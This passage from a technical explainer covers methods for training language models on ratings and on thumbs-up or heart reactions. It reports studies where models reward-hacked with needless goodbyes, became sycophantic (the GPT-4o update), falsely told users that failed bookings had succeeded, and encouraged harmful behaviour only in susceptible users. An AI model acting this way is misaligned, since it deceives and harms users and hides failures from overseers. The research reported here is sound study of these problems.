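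KTO may have been at a disadvantage. According to the paper's appendix, disapprovals had 1.58 times the weight of approvals on HelpSteer2, even though approvals were the minority. The rule in the previous section would have given approvals more weight. If the appendix doesn't contain a notation error, a better setting might have narrowed the gap. The researchers acknowledge that they had no real thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to test on.

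### DRO: learning the baseline

Direct reward optimisation (DRO), which Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, introduced, trains a second network to predict the baseline from the prompt. The prediction $V(x)$ is called a value function. The policy and the value function minimise the same squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}} = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

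The reward can be a score, or 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. At the start of training the log-ratio is zero, so the best value of $V$ is the average reward of the rated answers. On the hard prompt, with both answers rated, the best value of $V$ starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.62 as the policy changes.

The loss is zero when the policy is the best one and $V$ is the correct baseline, and the researchers prove that this is the only solution. If the error is zero for every answer, then $\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-V(x))/\beta}$. These probabilities must add up to one, which happens only if $V(x) = \beta\log Z(x)$.

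This proof requires ratings for every answer the reference model might give. With one rated answer per prompt, a sufficiently flexible value function could set $V(x)$ equal to that answer's reward, making the loss zero without changing the policy. DRO can learn from such data only if the value function cannot memorise individual prompts and gives similar prompts similar baselines.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also subtracts a baseline, but only to reduce noise. The policy generates the answers itself, so an error in the baseline averages out over them. DRO learns from a fixed set of answers, so the error doesn't average out and pushes the policy in the wrong direction. The researchers prove a bound on the resulting error in an answer's log-probability. The bound is proportional to the baseline error divided by $\beta$, and is smaller when the policy gives answers about as often as they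 appear in the data.

The researchers tested DRO on UltraFeedback with two T5 models, an older type of language model, of 770 million and 3 billion parameters. PaLM 2, a Google model, preferred DRO's answers to KTO's in 63.4% of cases for the smaller model and 57.5% for the larger one. However, DRO learned from numeric scores, while KTO learned from a thumbs up or down that the researchers assigned based on whether each score was above its batch's average. KTO therefore had less information, and the same answer could count as approved in one batch and disapproved in another. KTO also did best with a $\beta$ of 5, the highest of the three values tried, so a higher value might have helped.

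A more direct test of the baseline kept the scores and the loss the same. The smaller model beat its starting point 76.6% of the time with a separate baseline for each prompt, and 72.1% of the time with one value for the whole batch. When the judge compared the two versions directly, the one with separate baselines won 54.9% of the time. Separate baselines therefore help, but most of the improvement over the starting point doesn't depend on them. UltraFeedback has several rated answers per prompt, so none of these results shows how well DRO learns a baseline when each prompt has only one.

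DRO uses a separate network for the value function. When the policy and the value function shared one network, the win rate fell to 55.5%. *FlowRL* (2025), a later method for training on reasoning problems, uses a smaller addition that predicts $Z(x)$ from the language model's average internal representation of the prompt. *DISA* (2026) criticises learning the baseline and the policy together, because any error in the baseline passes directly into the policy's updates without showing up in the loss. It estimates the baseline before training starts and then keeps it fixed.

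### Estimating the baseline from samples

One way to estimate the baseline in advance is to sample $N$ answers from the reference model, score them and average $e^{r/\beta}$. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) does this and proves that the estimate is too low on average, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. For the hard prompt, a single sample gives a baseline of 0 or 1, with an average of 0.5, and two samples give an average of 0.56. The correct value is 0.62, so the second sample halves the error.

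Two samples work well here because the reward never exceeds 1 and $\beta$ is large. With a small $\beta$ and no upper limit on the reward, a few very rare answers can dominate the average. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that if rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, a usable estimate requires more than $10^{40}$ samples for each prompt.

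### QRPO: changing the reward so that the baseline is known

Their method, QRPO, avoids the estimate by replacing the reward with a quantile. An answer's quantile reward $q(x,y)$ is the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt whose reward is no higher. If rewards vary continuously, the quantiles of the reference model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 by definition, whatever the prompt. The baseline is then the same for all prompts, and one can calculate it exactly:

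$$b = \beta\log\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\log\big(\beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)\big).$$

When $\beta$ is 0.1, this is 0.77. QRPO minimises the same squared error as DRO, with the known baseline in place of the learned one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(q(x,y) - b - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

Suppose a reward model gives four reference answers rewards of 2, 5, 6 and 9. An answer with a reward of 7 is at least as good as three of the four, so its quantile is 0.75. This is just below the baseline, so the answer's probability should fall by about 18%. An answer with a reward of 10 has a quantile of 1, and its probability should become ten times as high. Only the top 23% of the reference model's answers should become more likely, or the top 5% with a $\beta$ of 0.01.

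Quantiles keep the order of the answers to a prompt but discard how good the answers are overall. If all the reference answers are excellent, the worst of them still has a quantile near 0, and training makes it much less likely, just as it would if the answer were terrible. QRPO therefore solves the baseline problem by discarding part of the information that absolute ratings carry and comparisons don't. Developers can transform the quantile to change how much the top answers count and still compute the baseline, but this doesn't restore the lost information.

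### Tests of QRPO

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with three methods that learn from pairs. DPO uses only which answer is better. SimPO does too, but corrects for length. REBEL uses the difference between the two rewards. All the rewards for chat came from ArmoRM, and each method had the same budget of 225 trained models. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two models and two training datasets:

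| | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 |

QRPO was best or tied for best every time, though its lead over SimPO was never more than three points.

They also trained the Llama model to solve programming problems from LeetCode, using the share of test cases a program passed as the reward. The average share rose from 20.9% to 32.7% with QRPO and to 30.2% with DPO. The 2.5-point gap is fairly small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4). The researchers suggest that DPO loses information when it reduces pass rates to preferences. But REBEL keeps the size of the difference between two pass rates and reached only 26.1%, so lost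 information can't be the whole explanation.

QRPO needs extra computation to generate and score the reference answers, but only once, before training. The experiments used between 1 and 20 reference answers per prompt. Using more steadily improved results when the training answers came from the reference model, but made little difference when the training answers came from a stronger model. For the Magpie-Air results in the table, QRPO used one reference answer per prompt, so the quantile was 1 if the training answer scored at least as high as the reference answer and 0 otherwise. In this case QRPO learns from comparisons, even though it was designed for absolute rewards.

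The researchers left out DRO because it needs a second network and has no public code. They also left out KTO because earlier work had found it weaker than DPO and SimPO. Their results therefore don't show which remedy for the baseline problem works best.

### Rewards with only a few values

QRPO's formula fails for thumbs-up/down ratings because their quantiles aren't spread evenly. On the easy prompt, both answers have a quantile of 1, since no reference answer is better. With a $\beta$ of 1, the formula gives a baseline of 0.54, so training would again try to push both answers up. The correct baseline for these quantiles is 1 on the easy prompt and 0.78 on the hard one.

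Matrenok and colleagues derive a version for rewards that take fewer than about ten values, which would also cover a five-point scale. For each prompt, it samples answers from the reference model and counts how often each value occurs. They include it for completeness and don't test it in their experiments.

With thumbs, quantiles aren't even necessary. If raters would approve of a share $p$ of the reference model's answers to a prompt, and a thumbs-up is worth 1 and a thumbs-down 0, the baseline is

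$$b(x) = \beta\log\big(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\big).$$

This gives the values 1 and 0.62 from the original example. But $p$ is hard to find, because a user who rates one answer doesn't rate the others the model might have given. A developer would have to generate those answers and score them with a reward model, which would have to be trained first.

### Using the answers nobody rated

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, start from a drawback of comparisons. Because the baseline cancels, DPO's loss stays the same if the log-probabilities of both answers fall by the same amount. In practice both often fall, and the probability goes to answers nobody has judged. In one of their runs, DPO's answers became much longer during training and its win rate dropped sharply.

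Their method, PRO, works with comparisons, scores or thumbs. It raises the probability of answers with above-average feedback and lowers that of the others, while a penalty discourages large differences in implied reward between any two answers. The penalty also covers the unrated answers, which PRO treats as a single answer. Its probability is one minus the total probability of the rated answers, so no extra sampling is necessary. The unrated answers provide a fixed reference point, which a pair of answers alone lacks. The researchers prove that, at the best solution, answers with above-average feedback gain probability relative to the unrated answers, and those with below-average feedback lose it.

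On UltraFeedback pairs split into separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, PRO gave Mistral 7B a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 20.5%, against 17.4% for KTO. DPO reached 18.4% on the original pairs. The researchers also discarded 99% of the approved answers in Anthropic-HH before training Pythia-6.9B. With settings tuned on the full data, KTO then won only 22.6% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred answers, and PRO won 5.6%. Both models produced repetitive, meaningless text, and a larger $\beta$ didn't help. Making PRO's penalty seven times as strong raised its win rate to 57.2%, slightly above the 53.4% it had reached with all the data. PRO can therefore cope with very unbalanced labels, but only if a developer also tunes the strength of the penalty.

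## Thumbs and reactions from users of deployed chatbots

In most of the thumbs experiments in the last two sections, researchers made the labels from comparisons or scores, so they controlled which answers had a label. Users of a real chatbot choose whether to react and rarely do, so approval rates depend on who reacts as well as on how good the answers are.

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 2025) that it teaches its models partly through "user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback". According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user clicks a thumb, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train models on it. Neither company explains in these documents how much thumbs count compared with other training data.

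### What a click measures

The chance that an answer gets a thumbs-up is the product of two other chances:

$$P(\text{thumbs-up}) = P(\text{user reacts}) \times P(\text{positive} \mid \text{user reacts}).$$

The second factor is the approval rate, the share of reactions that are positive. It can differ greatly from the share of users who are satisfied. Suppose 1,000 people see a fix for a programming error and another 1,000 see advice about a break-up. Both answers satisfy 80% of their readers, but different readers bother to react:

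| | Programming fix | Break-up advice |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 800 | 800 |
| Share of them who click thumbs-up | 1% | 3% |
| Dissatisfied users | 200 | 200 |
| Share of them who click thumbs-down | 4% | 2% |
| Thumbs-up | 8 | 24 |
| Thumbs-down | 8 | 4 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 86% |

If $p$ is the share of satisfied users, and $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the shares of satisfied and dissatisfied users who react, then

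$$\frac{\text{thumbs-up}}{\text{thumbs-down}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{s_+}{s_-}.$$

The first factor is 4 for both answers. The second is 1/4 for the programming fix and 3/2 for the advice. Multiplying the factors gives ratios of 1 and 6. Collecting more reactions doesn't help, because the ratios would stay the same.

Comparing answers to the same prompt would remove the difference only if it depended entirely on the prompt, but an answer can also affect who reacts to it. A warm goodbye is more likely to get a heart than a correct line of code, even if the user values the code more.

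### Correcting for silent users

Some signals, such as hearts or copying an answer, can only be positive. A developer who counts every answer without a click as disliked will mislabel the ones that users liked without clicking anything.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat a click as the result of two hidden events: the user likes the answer, and the user is inclined to act. They train one network to predict the probability $p$ of the first and another to predict the probability $t$ of the second. If there is no click, the probability that the user liked the answer anyway is

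$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{no click}) = \frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}.$$

Suppose the probability $p$ that a user is satisfied with an answer is 0.8. If satisfied users click thumbs-up 10% of the time ($t = 0.1$), the absence of a click lowers that probability only to 0.78. If they click 90% of the time ($t = 0.9$), it falls to 0.29. The reward model then learns from these probabilities instead of treating every missing click as dislike.

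The researchers tested the method on clicks they simulated from existing ratings. On UltraFeedback, the resulting reward model explained 52% of the variance in the true labels, compared with 15% when a missing click was treated as a dislike. On HelpSteer, the figures were 31% and 12%.

Real clicks may be much harder to correct, because they reveal only the product of $p$ and $t$. An answer that 80% of users like and 10% would act on gets as many clicks as one that 10% like and 80% would act on. The two networks' losses have the same form, so swapping their predictions would fit the clicks equally well. The researchers prove that the correction is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are right, but a developer can't check that from clicks alone. Asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied could provide better evidence, although some would ignore the question too.

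### Meta's experiment with hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on heart reactions to its Meta AI chatbot. Users can leave a heart by holding a finger on a message, and about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one.

The researchers chose hearts partly because users who left more of them were more likely to keep using the product. When the share of a new user's first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For the same increase in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower. These are correlations, and people who already like a product may both leave hearts and return.

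The team built a dataset of a million examples and oversampled answers with hearts so that they made up 10% of it. A classifier based on Llama 3 8B took up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, the latest prompt and the answer as input, and predicted whether the answer had received a heart. All answers without a heart counted as negative examples. Given one later answer with a heart and one without, the classifier scored the one with a heart higher about 85% of the time.

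The classifier was even better at predicting how users would react to a whole model. The researchers had ten versions of the chatbot's model answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the classifier's scores for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave heart reactions when they tried the versions. Meta could therefore use the classifier to spot an unpopular model before releasing it. But the test shows only that the classifier predicts heart reactions, and the researchers found it poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

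The classifier also penalised justified refusals, because users rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped. The researchers left most of the data unchanged and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both learned from annotators' comparisons. The weight on the heart classifier was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Finally, they ran an A/B test, which assigns users to different versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each:

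| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness reward | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Even the 28% increase is only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. This interval assumes that messages are independent, but one user can send many, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

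Han and colleagues give the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little, because the helpfulness model was trained on comparisons, which leave the zero point of its rewards arbitrary. The loss was clearly larger with the higher weight, but the percentages don't measure how much worse users would find the answers. Safety violations rose by about the same amount with either weight.

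The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users already left them most often. With the higher weight, the model also learned to end conversations unnecessarily with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In one example, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

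This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data. The classifier could learn that goodbyes tend to receive hearts, but not that users had first got what they wanted.

The goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% increase. If messages with "bye" always get twice as many hearts, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the heart rate by only about 2%. The rest must have come from something else, such as the friendlier tone. It is hard to say whether a friendlier tone is an improvement, since some users may want a warmer chatbot.

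The problem seems to be mainly what hearts measure, not learning from single labels. In a separate experiment, the researchers took a public dataset of comparisons, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only about three percentage points less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the comparisons. Unlike hearts, these labels did not depend on users choosing whether to react.

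### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI thinks this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy.

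The thumbs reward was one of several changes in the update, which also included changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part" once combined. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes only the thumbs reward, so the size of that reward's effect is unknown.

Before release, the new model did well in automated evaluations, and users seemed to like it in small A/B tests, which measured thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, training on thumbs can increase flattery, and a test that counts thumbs will record the increase as an improvement.

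Return visits may have had the same bias. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. By this account, a version called "HH" internally won the A/B tests because its users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but managers approved it.

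OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and the next day began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. The company first said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

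### Learning which users to manipulate

A model that knows something about its users can learn to treat them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was the chatbot, and in most settings the same model also played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations with KTO, the unary objective described earlier, and repeated this cycle several times.

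The chatbot began with ordinary safety training, but within a few rounds it learned harmful ways to earn approval. In one setting it tried to book travel for users, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it themselves, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug abuse, and the chatbot learned to provide it.

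The researchers then made only some of the users in the second setting susceptible. These users approved of harmful encouragement, while the others preferred good advice. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while advising almost everyone else appropriately. Encouraging everyone would have annoyed 98% of users, but a chatbot that distinguishes the two groups can please both. The effect persisted even when the background details didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

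An average over all users would hardly reveal such behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety data made little difference in the drug-abuse setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and started trying to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

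The simulation shows what a model can learn from users who reward it for harming them, but not how many real users would do so. The researchers instructed the simulated users to respond as they did, and describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. Paid annotators can make similar mistakes, but a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can't target that person's weaknesses.

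### What users of Claude approve of

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. A language model flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. Flagged conversations in all three categories had above-average approval rates.

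The approval rate was also above average when users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they hadn't noticed. It was well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice or judgement in ways that conflicted with their values, and users expressed regret in many of those conversations. Users can therefore report harm with a thumbs-down, but only if they recognise the harm before they click.

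These results don't prove that people prefer harmful answers. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer, and people who rely heavily on a chatbot may be more lenient raters. The people who react can also change over time. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users have a reason to complain, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the data. Sharma and colleagues therefore could not tell whether a rise in flagged conversations during 2025 reflected a change in the chatbot, its users or the people who chose to rate it.

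A reward model doesn't necessarily reproduce the bias in full. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to choose the answer with the highest reward from up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful answers. This didn't substantially change the share of harmful answers, so the reward model didn't strongly favour them or reliably discourage them.

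### The case for learning from users

Reactions cost a developer almost nothing and keep arriving as the product and its users change. They also come from the people the product is for. Han and colleagues argue that trained annotators, who follow a company's guidelines, may not share the priorities of ordinary users. An annotator reading someone else's conversation may not know what that person needed, or whether a suggested fix worked.

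Users can also notice mistakes that models miss. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this with written complaints. They planted errors in 2,000 answers, for example by changing a command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account, and had a language model write the complaints. They also collected 1,000 real complaints from public conversations. Two models then revised each answer, once with the complaint and once without it. The table shows how often a revision fixed the problem, according to a language model judge:

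| | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The usual way of evaluating revisions can hide this benefit. The researchers selected the real cases where the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem and the other revision had not, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the two without seeing the complaint. It preferred the successful revision in 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen. Developers who rely on such comparisons could conclude that user feedback is useless when the judge has missed the same mistake as the model.

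The evidence from planted errors is stronger than the evidence from real complaints. When people checked the judge's decisions about which problems a revision had fixed, Cohen's kappa was 0.81 for planted errors and 0.24 for real complaints. Testing whether a revision addresses a complaint also favors revisions based on that complaint, even if the user was wrong.

A written complaint can explain what to fix, so the experiment doesn't show that thumbs are equally useful. The text also helps distinguish general problems from personal wishes. In the real conversations, a language model judged that only 47.9% of the complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The rest included cases like a user asking for a pasta recipe and only later mentioning that it should be vegan. A thumbs-down on the first recipe would have looked the same as one from a user who had found a mistake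 in it.

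## Converting ratings into comparisons or approvals

Developers often have ratings but want to use training methods such as DPO, which needs comparisons, or KTO and BCO, which need approvals and disapprovals. A simple rule can convert the ratings, but the choice of rule determines how many training examples it produces and what a model can learn from them.

### Four scored answers

Suppose one rater scores four answers to the same prompt on a five-point scale. A gets 5, B and C get 4, and D gets 2. The answers form six pairs, one of which is a tie. Common rules give these results:

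| Rule | Training examples |
|---|---|
| Sort every pair and drop ties | 5 comparisons: A over B, C and D; B and C over D |
| Require a gap of at least 2 | 3 comparisons: A, B and C over D |
| Pair the best answer with each of the others | 3 comparisons: A over B, C and D |
| Pair the best answer with a random other | 1 comparison: A over B, C or D |
| Pair the best answer with the worst | 1 comparison: A over D |
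| Sort every pair and record the gap | 5 comparisons, with gaps of 1, 1, 3, 2 and 2 |
| Approve scores of 4 or more | 3 approvals, 1 disapproval |
| Approve only scores of 5 | 1 approval, 3 disapprovals |

If a rater gives answers A, B, C and D scores of 5, 4, 4 and 2, sorting them keeps their order but loses the gaps between scores. It also discards the tie between B and C, although the rater might still prefer one of them. Recording the gaps preserves everything except the overall level, since scores of 4, 3, 3 and 1 would give identical data. Applying an approval threshold keeps some information about the level, because four bad answers get four disapprovals. But it no longer distinguishes A from B if a 4 counts as approval, or B from D if only a 5 does.

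The five comparisons come from only four scores, so they contain less evidence than five separate judgements would. If D deserved a 5 and the 2 was a slip, three of the five comparisons are wrong. Requiring a gap of at least 2 leaves only wrong comparisons. Converting the scores to approvals with a threshold of 4 gives one wrong label out of four.

Ranking two answers by their scores removes the rater's offset if the same person scored both. However, requiring a minimum gap between the scores gives more influence to raters who spread their scores widely. Someone who scores three answers 1, 3 and 5 supplies three comparisons with a gap of at least 2, while someone who scores them 2, 3 and 4 supplies only one.

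### Using the size of the gap

There are several ways to include the gap in training. Let $m$ be the gap between two scores and $\Delta r$ the difference between the predicted rewards of the winner and the loser. The Bradley-Terry loss can use $m$ as a margin or as a weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta r - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{weight}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta r).$$

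REBEL, one of the methods that Matrenok and colleagues compared with QRPO, instead fits the gap directly with a squared error, $(\Delta r - m)^2$. If a model currently predicts a reward difference of 1 for both A over B and A over D, the losses are:

| | A over B (gap 1) | A over D (gap 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| With a margin | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| With a weight | 0.31 | 0.94 |
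| Squared error | 0 | 4 |

Weighting comparisons by the rating gap makes a pair rated three grades apart count three times as much as a pair one grade apart, but it doesn't set a target for the difference in reward. For the pair three grades apart, a margin pushes that difference above 3, and a squared error pushes it to exactly 3. All three methods assume that the steps between grades are equal, which using only the order of the ratings avoids.

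### A minimum gap for political statements

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) compared two versions of the sorting rule. They trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, to write statements that people with different political views could accept. Groups of four or five people in the UK wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. Each person then rated the model's statements from 1 to 7, once for agreement and once for quality.

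Participants rated every statement twice, and the researchers kept only the 1,028 of 1,524 people whose two sets of ratings were reasonably consistent. They formed all pairs from each person's agreement ratings and dropped pairs whose ratings differed by one point or less. This left 10,434 comparisons for training and validating the reward model.

The researchers had also tried dropping only ties. Also dropping pairs rated one point apart made training faster and gave better results on validation data, even when that data included such pairs. One-point differences were probably so noisy that they did more harm than good, even with the least consistent raters excluded.

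The researchers used statements with a mean quality rating above 5 as examples for supervised fine-tuning. They tried five thresholds between 4 and 6, and 5 worked best. A higher threshold selects better statements but leaves fewer of them.

Converting the agreement ratings into comparisons discarded each person's overall level of agreement. Someone who gives every statement a 2 and someone who gives every statement a 6 both produce no comparisons. This loss does no harm in the finished system, which writes 16 statements, predicts each person's reward for each statement and picks the one with the highest average. Adding a constant to one person's rewards raises all 16 averages equally, so the same statement is picked. The missing level would matter for some other ways of combining a group's preferences.

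But if the system should pick the statement that is best for whoever likes it least, the constants affect who that person is, and comparisons can't determine the constants. Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between these ways of choosing in people's average or lowest ratings, and the missing constants may be one reason.

### UltraFeedback and its mistaken tens

*UltraFeedback* (2023) used AI feedback to avoid the time and cost of human annotation. Its dataset has about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different language models, rated by GPT-4. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with one of the other three, chosen at random, and trained a chatbot on these pairs with DPO. They chose the loser at random, rather than always using the lowest-scoring answer, to make the comparisons more varied and more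 difficult. This keeps only one of the six possible pairs for each prompt.

In November 2023, the data annotation company Argilla sorted the winning answers by score and noticed that many with the top score of 10 were useless and had very negative written critiques from GPT-4. According to *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (2023), a bug report by the Argilla developer dvsrepo, an error had turned scores of 1 or less into 10 or another high score.

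Argilla narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 cases. The number is approximate, partly because the developers looked for negative critiques with an automatic classifier that made mistakes. One critique it labelled as positive included the complaint that the chatbot had "provided no output".

Zephyr's rule is especially vulnerable to this kind of error because an answer mistakenly scored 10 almost always wins its comparison. The 2,000 cases are about 0.8% of UltraFeedback's 256,000 answers, but they could corrupt about 3% of the comparisons.

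Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* describes a new version of the data that replaces GPT-4's overall score with the average of its separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Tunstall and colleagues write that they used the highest mean score, but according to Argilla, Zephyr's data used the overall score. In the new version, the winning response changed for about half of the prompts. The error can explain only a small part of this, so most of the changes must have come from the change of score.

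Argilla then trained its own model, Notus, from the same starting point and with the same method as Zephyr. On AlpacaEval, Notus won 91.4% of its comparisons and Zephyr won 90.6%, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in Zephyr's result. On MT-Bench, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr 7.34. Changing half of the winners made no clear difference on these tests, perhaps because many of the old and new winners were about equally good. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the error, because Argilla changed the type of score at the same time.

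Argilla later removed prompts that also appear in the TruthfulQA benchmark. According to its collection *preference datasets for dpo*, another version keeps all the losing answers for each prompt instead of picking one at random.

All these versions reduce several ratings to a single verdict. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) points out that this forces a choice between values when helpfulness and safety conflict. A similar problem can arise between helpfulness and honesty. Suppose one answer gets 5 for helpfulness and instruction-following but 3 for honesty and truthfulness, and another gets 4 for helpfulness, instruction-following and honesty but 3 for truthfulness. The first wins on average, 4 to 3.75, and the comparison no longer shows that it was rated lower for honesty.

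### Choosing the losing answer

A comparison can mislead a model if both answers are better than what it usually writes. In the example with four scores, if the model's usual answers would get a 3, A and B would both be improvements, but a comparison between them teaches the model to favour A at B's expense. Matrenok and colleagues give this as one reason to train on scores directly. They also found that DPO and SimPO, which convert scores into preferences, led to more length bias than QRPO and REBEL.

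With Zephyr's rule, the loser is B or C two times out of three. Pairing the best answer with the worst, as WildReward also did, avoids the problem here because D is worse than the model's usual answers. A larger gap in scores makes it more likely that the winner really is better, but extreme scores are also more likely to result from scoring errors, so choosing the extremes selects for those errors.

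### Whether converted ratings match direct comparisons

Converted ratings can replace direct comparisons only if people would choose the same answers either way. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) develops a statistical test of this. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that someone who compares items $i$ and $j$ directly chooses $i$, and $q_{ij}$ the probability that $i$ wins after conversion. If the two formats are equivalent, $p_{ij} = q_{ij}$ for every pair.

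The observed shares will differ by chance even if the probabilities are equal, so the test corrects for the expected noise. Suppose there are $k$ results for a pair in each format, and $i$ wins $X$ times in direct comparisons and $Y$ times after conversion. The pair then contributes

$$\frac{k(X^2 - X + Y^2 - Y) - 2(k-1)XY}{2k(k-1)}$$

to a total, $T$. On average this contribution is $\tfrac{k}{2}(p_{ij}-q_{ij})^2$, which is zero if the formats are equivalent. With ten results in each format, 8 wins against 6 contributes −0.02, because chance easily explains such a difference. A result of 9 against 3 contributes 1.63.

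To test whether $T$ is larger than chance would explain, the researchers pool the results for each pair, split them randomly into two groups of the original sizes and recalculate $T$. They repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which $T$ is at least as large as in the real data.

They applied the test to six of the crowdsourcing experiments by Shah and colleagues described earlier:

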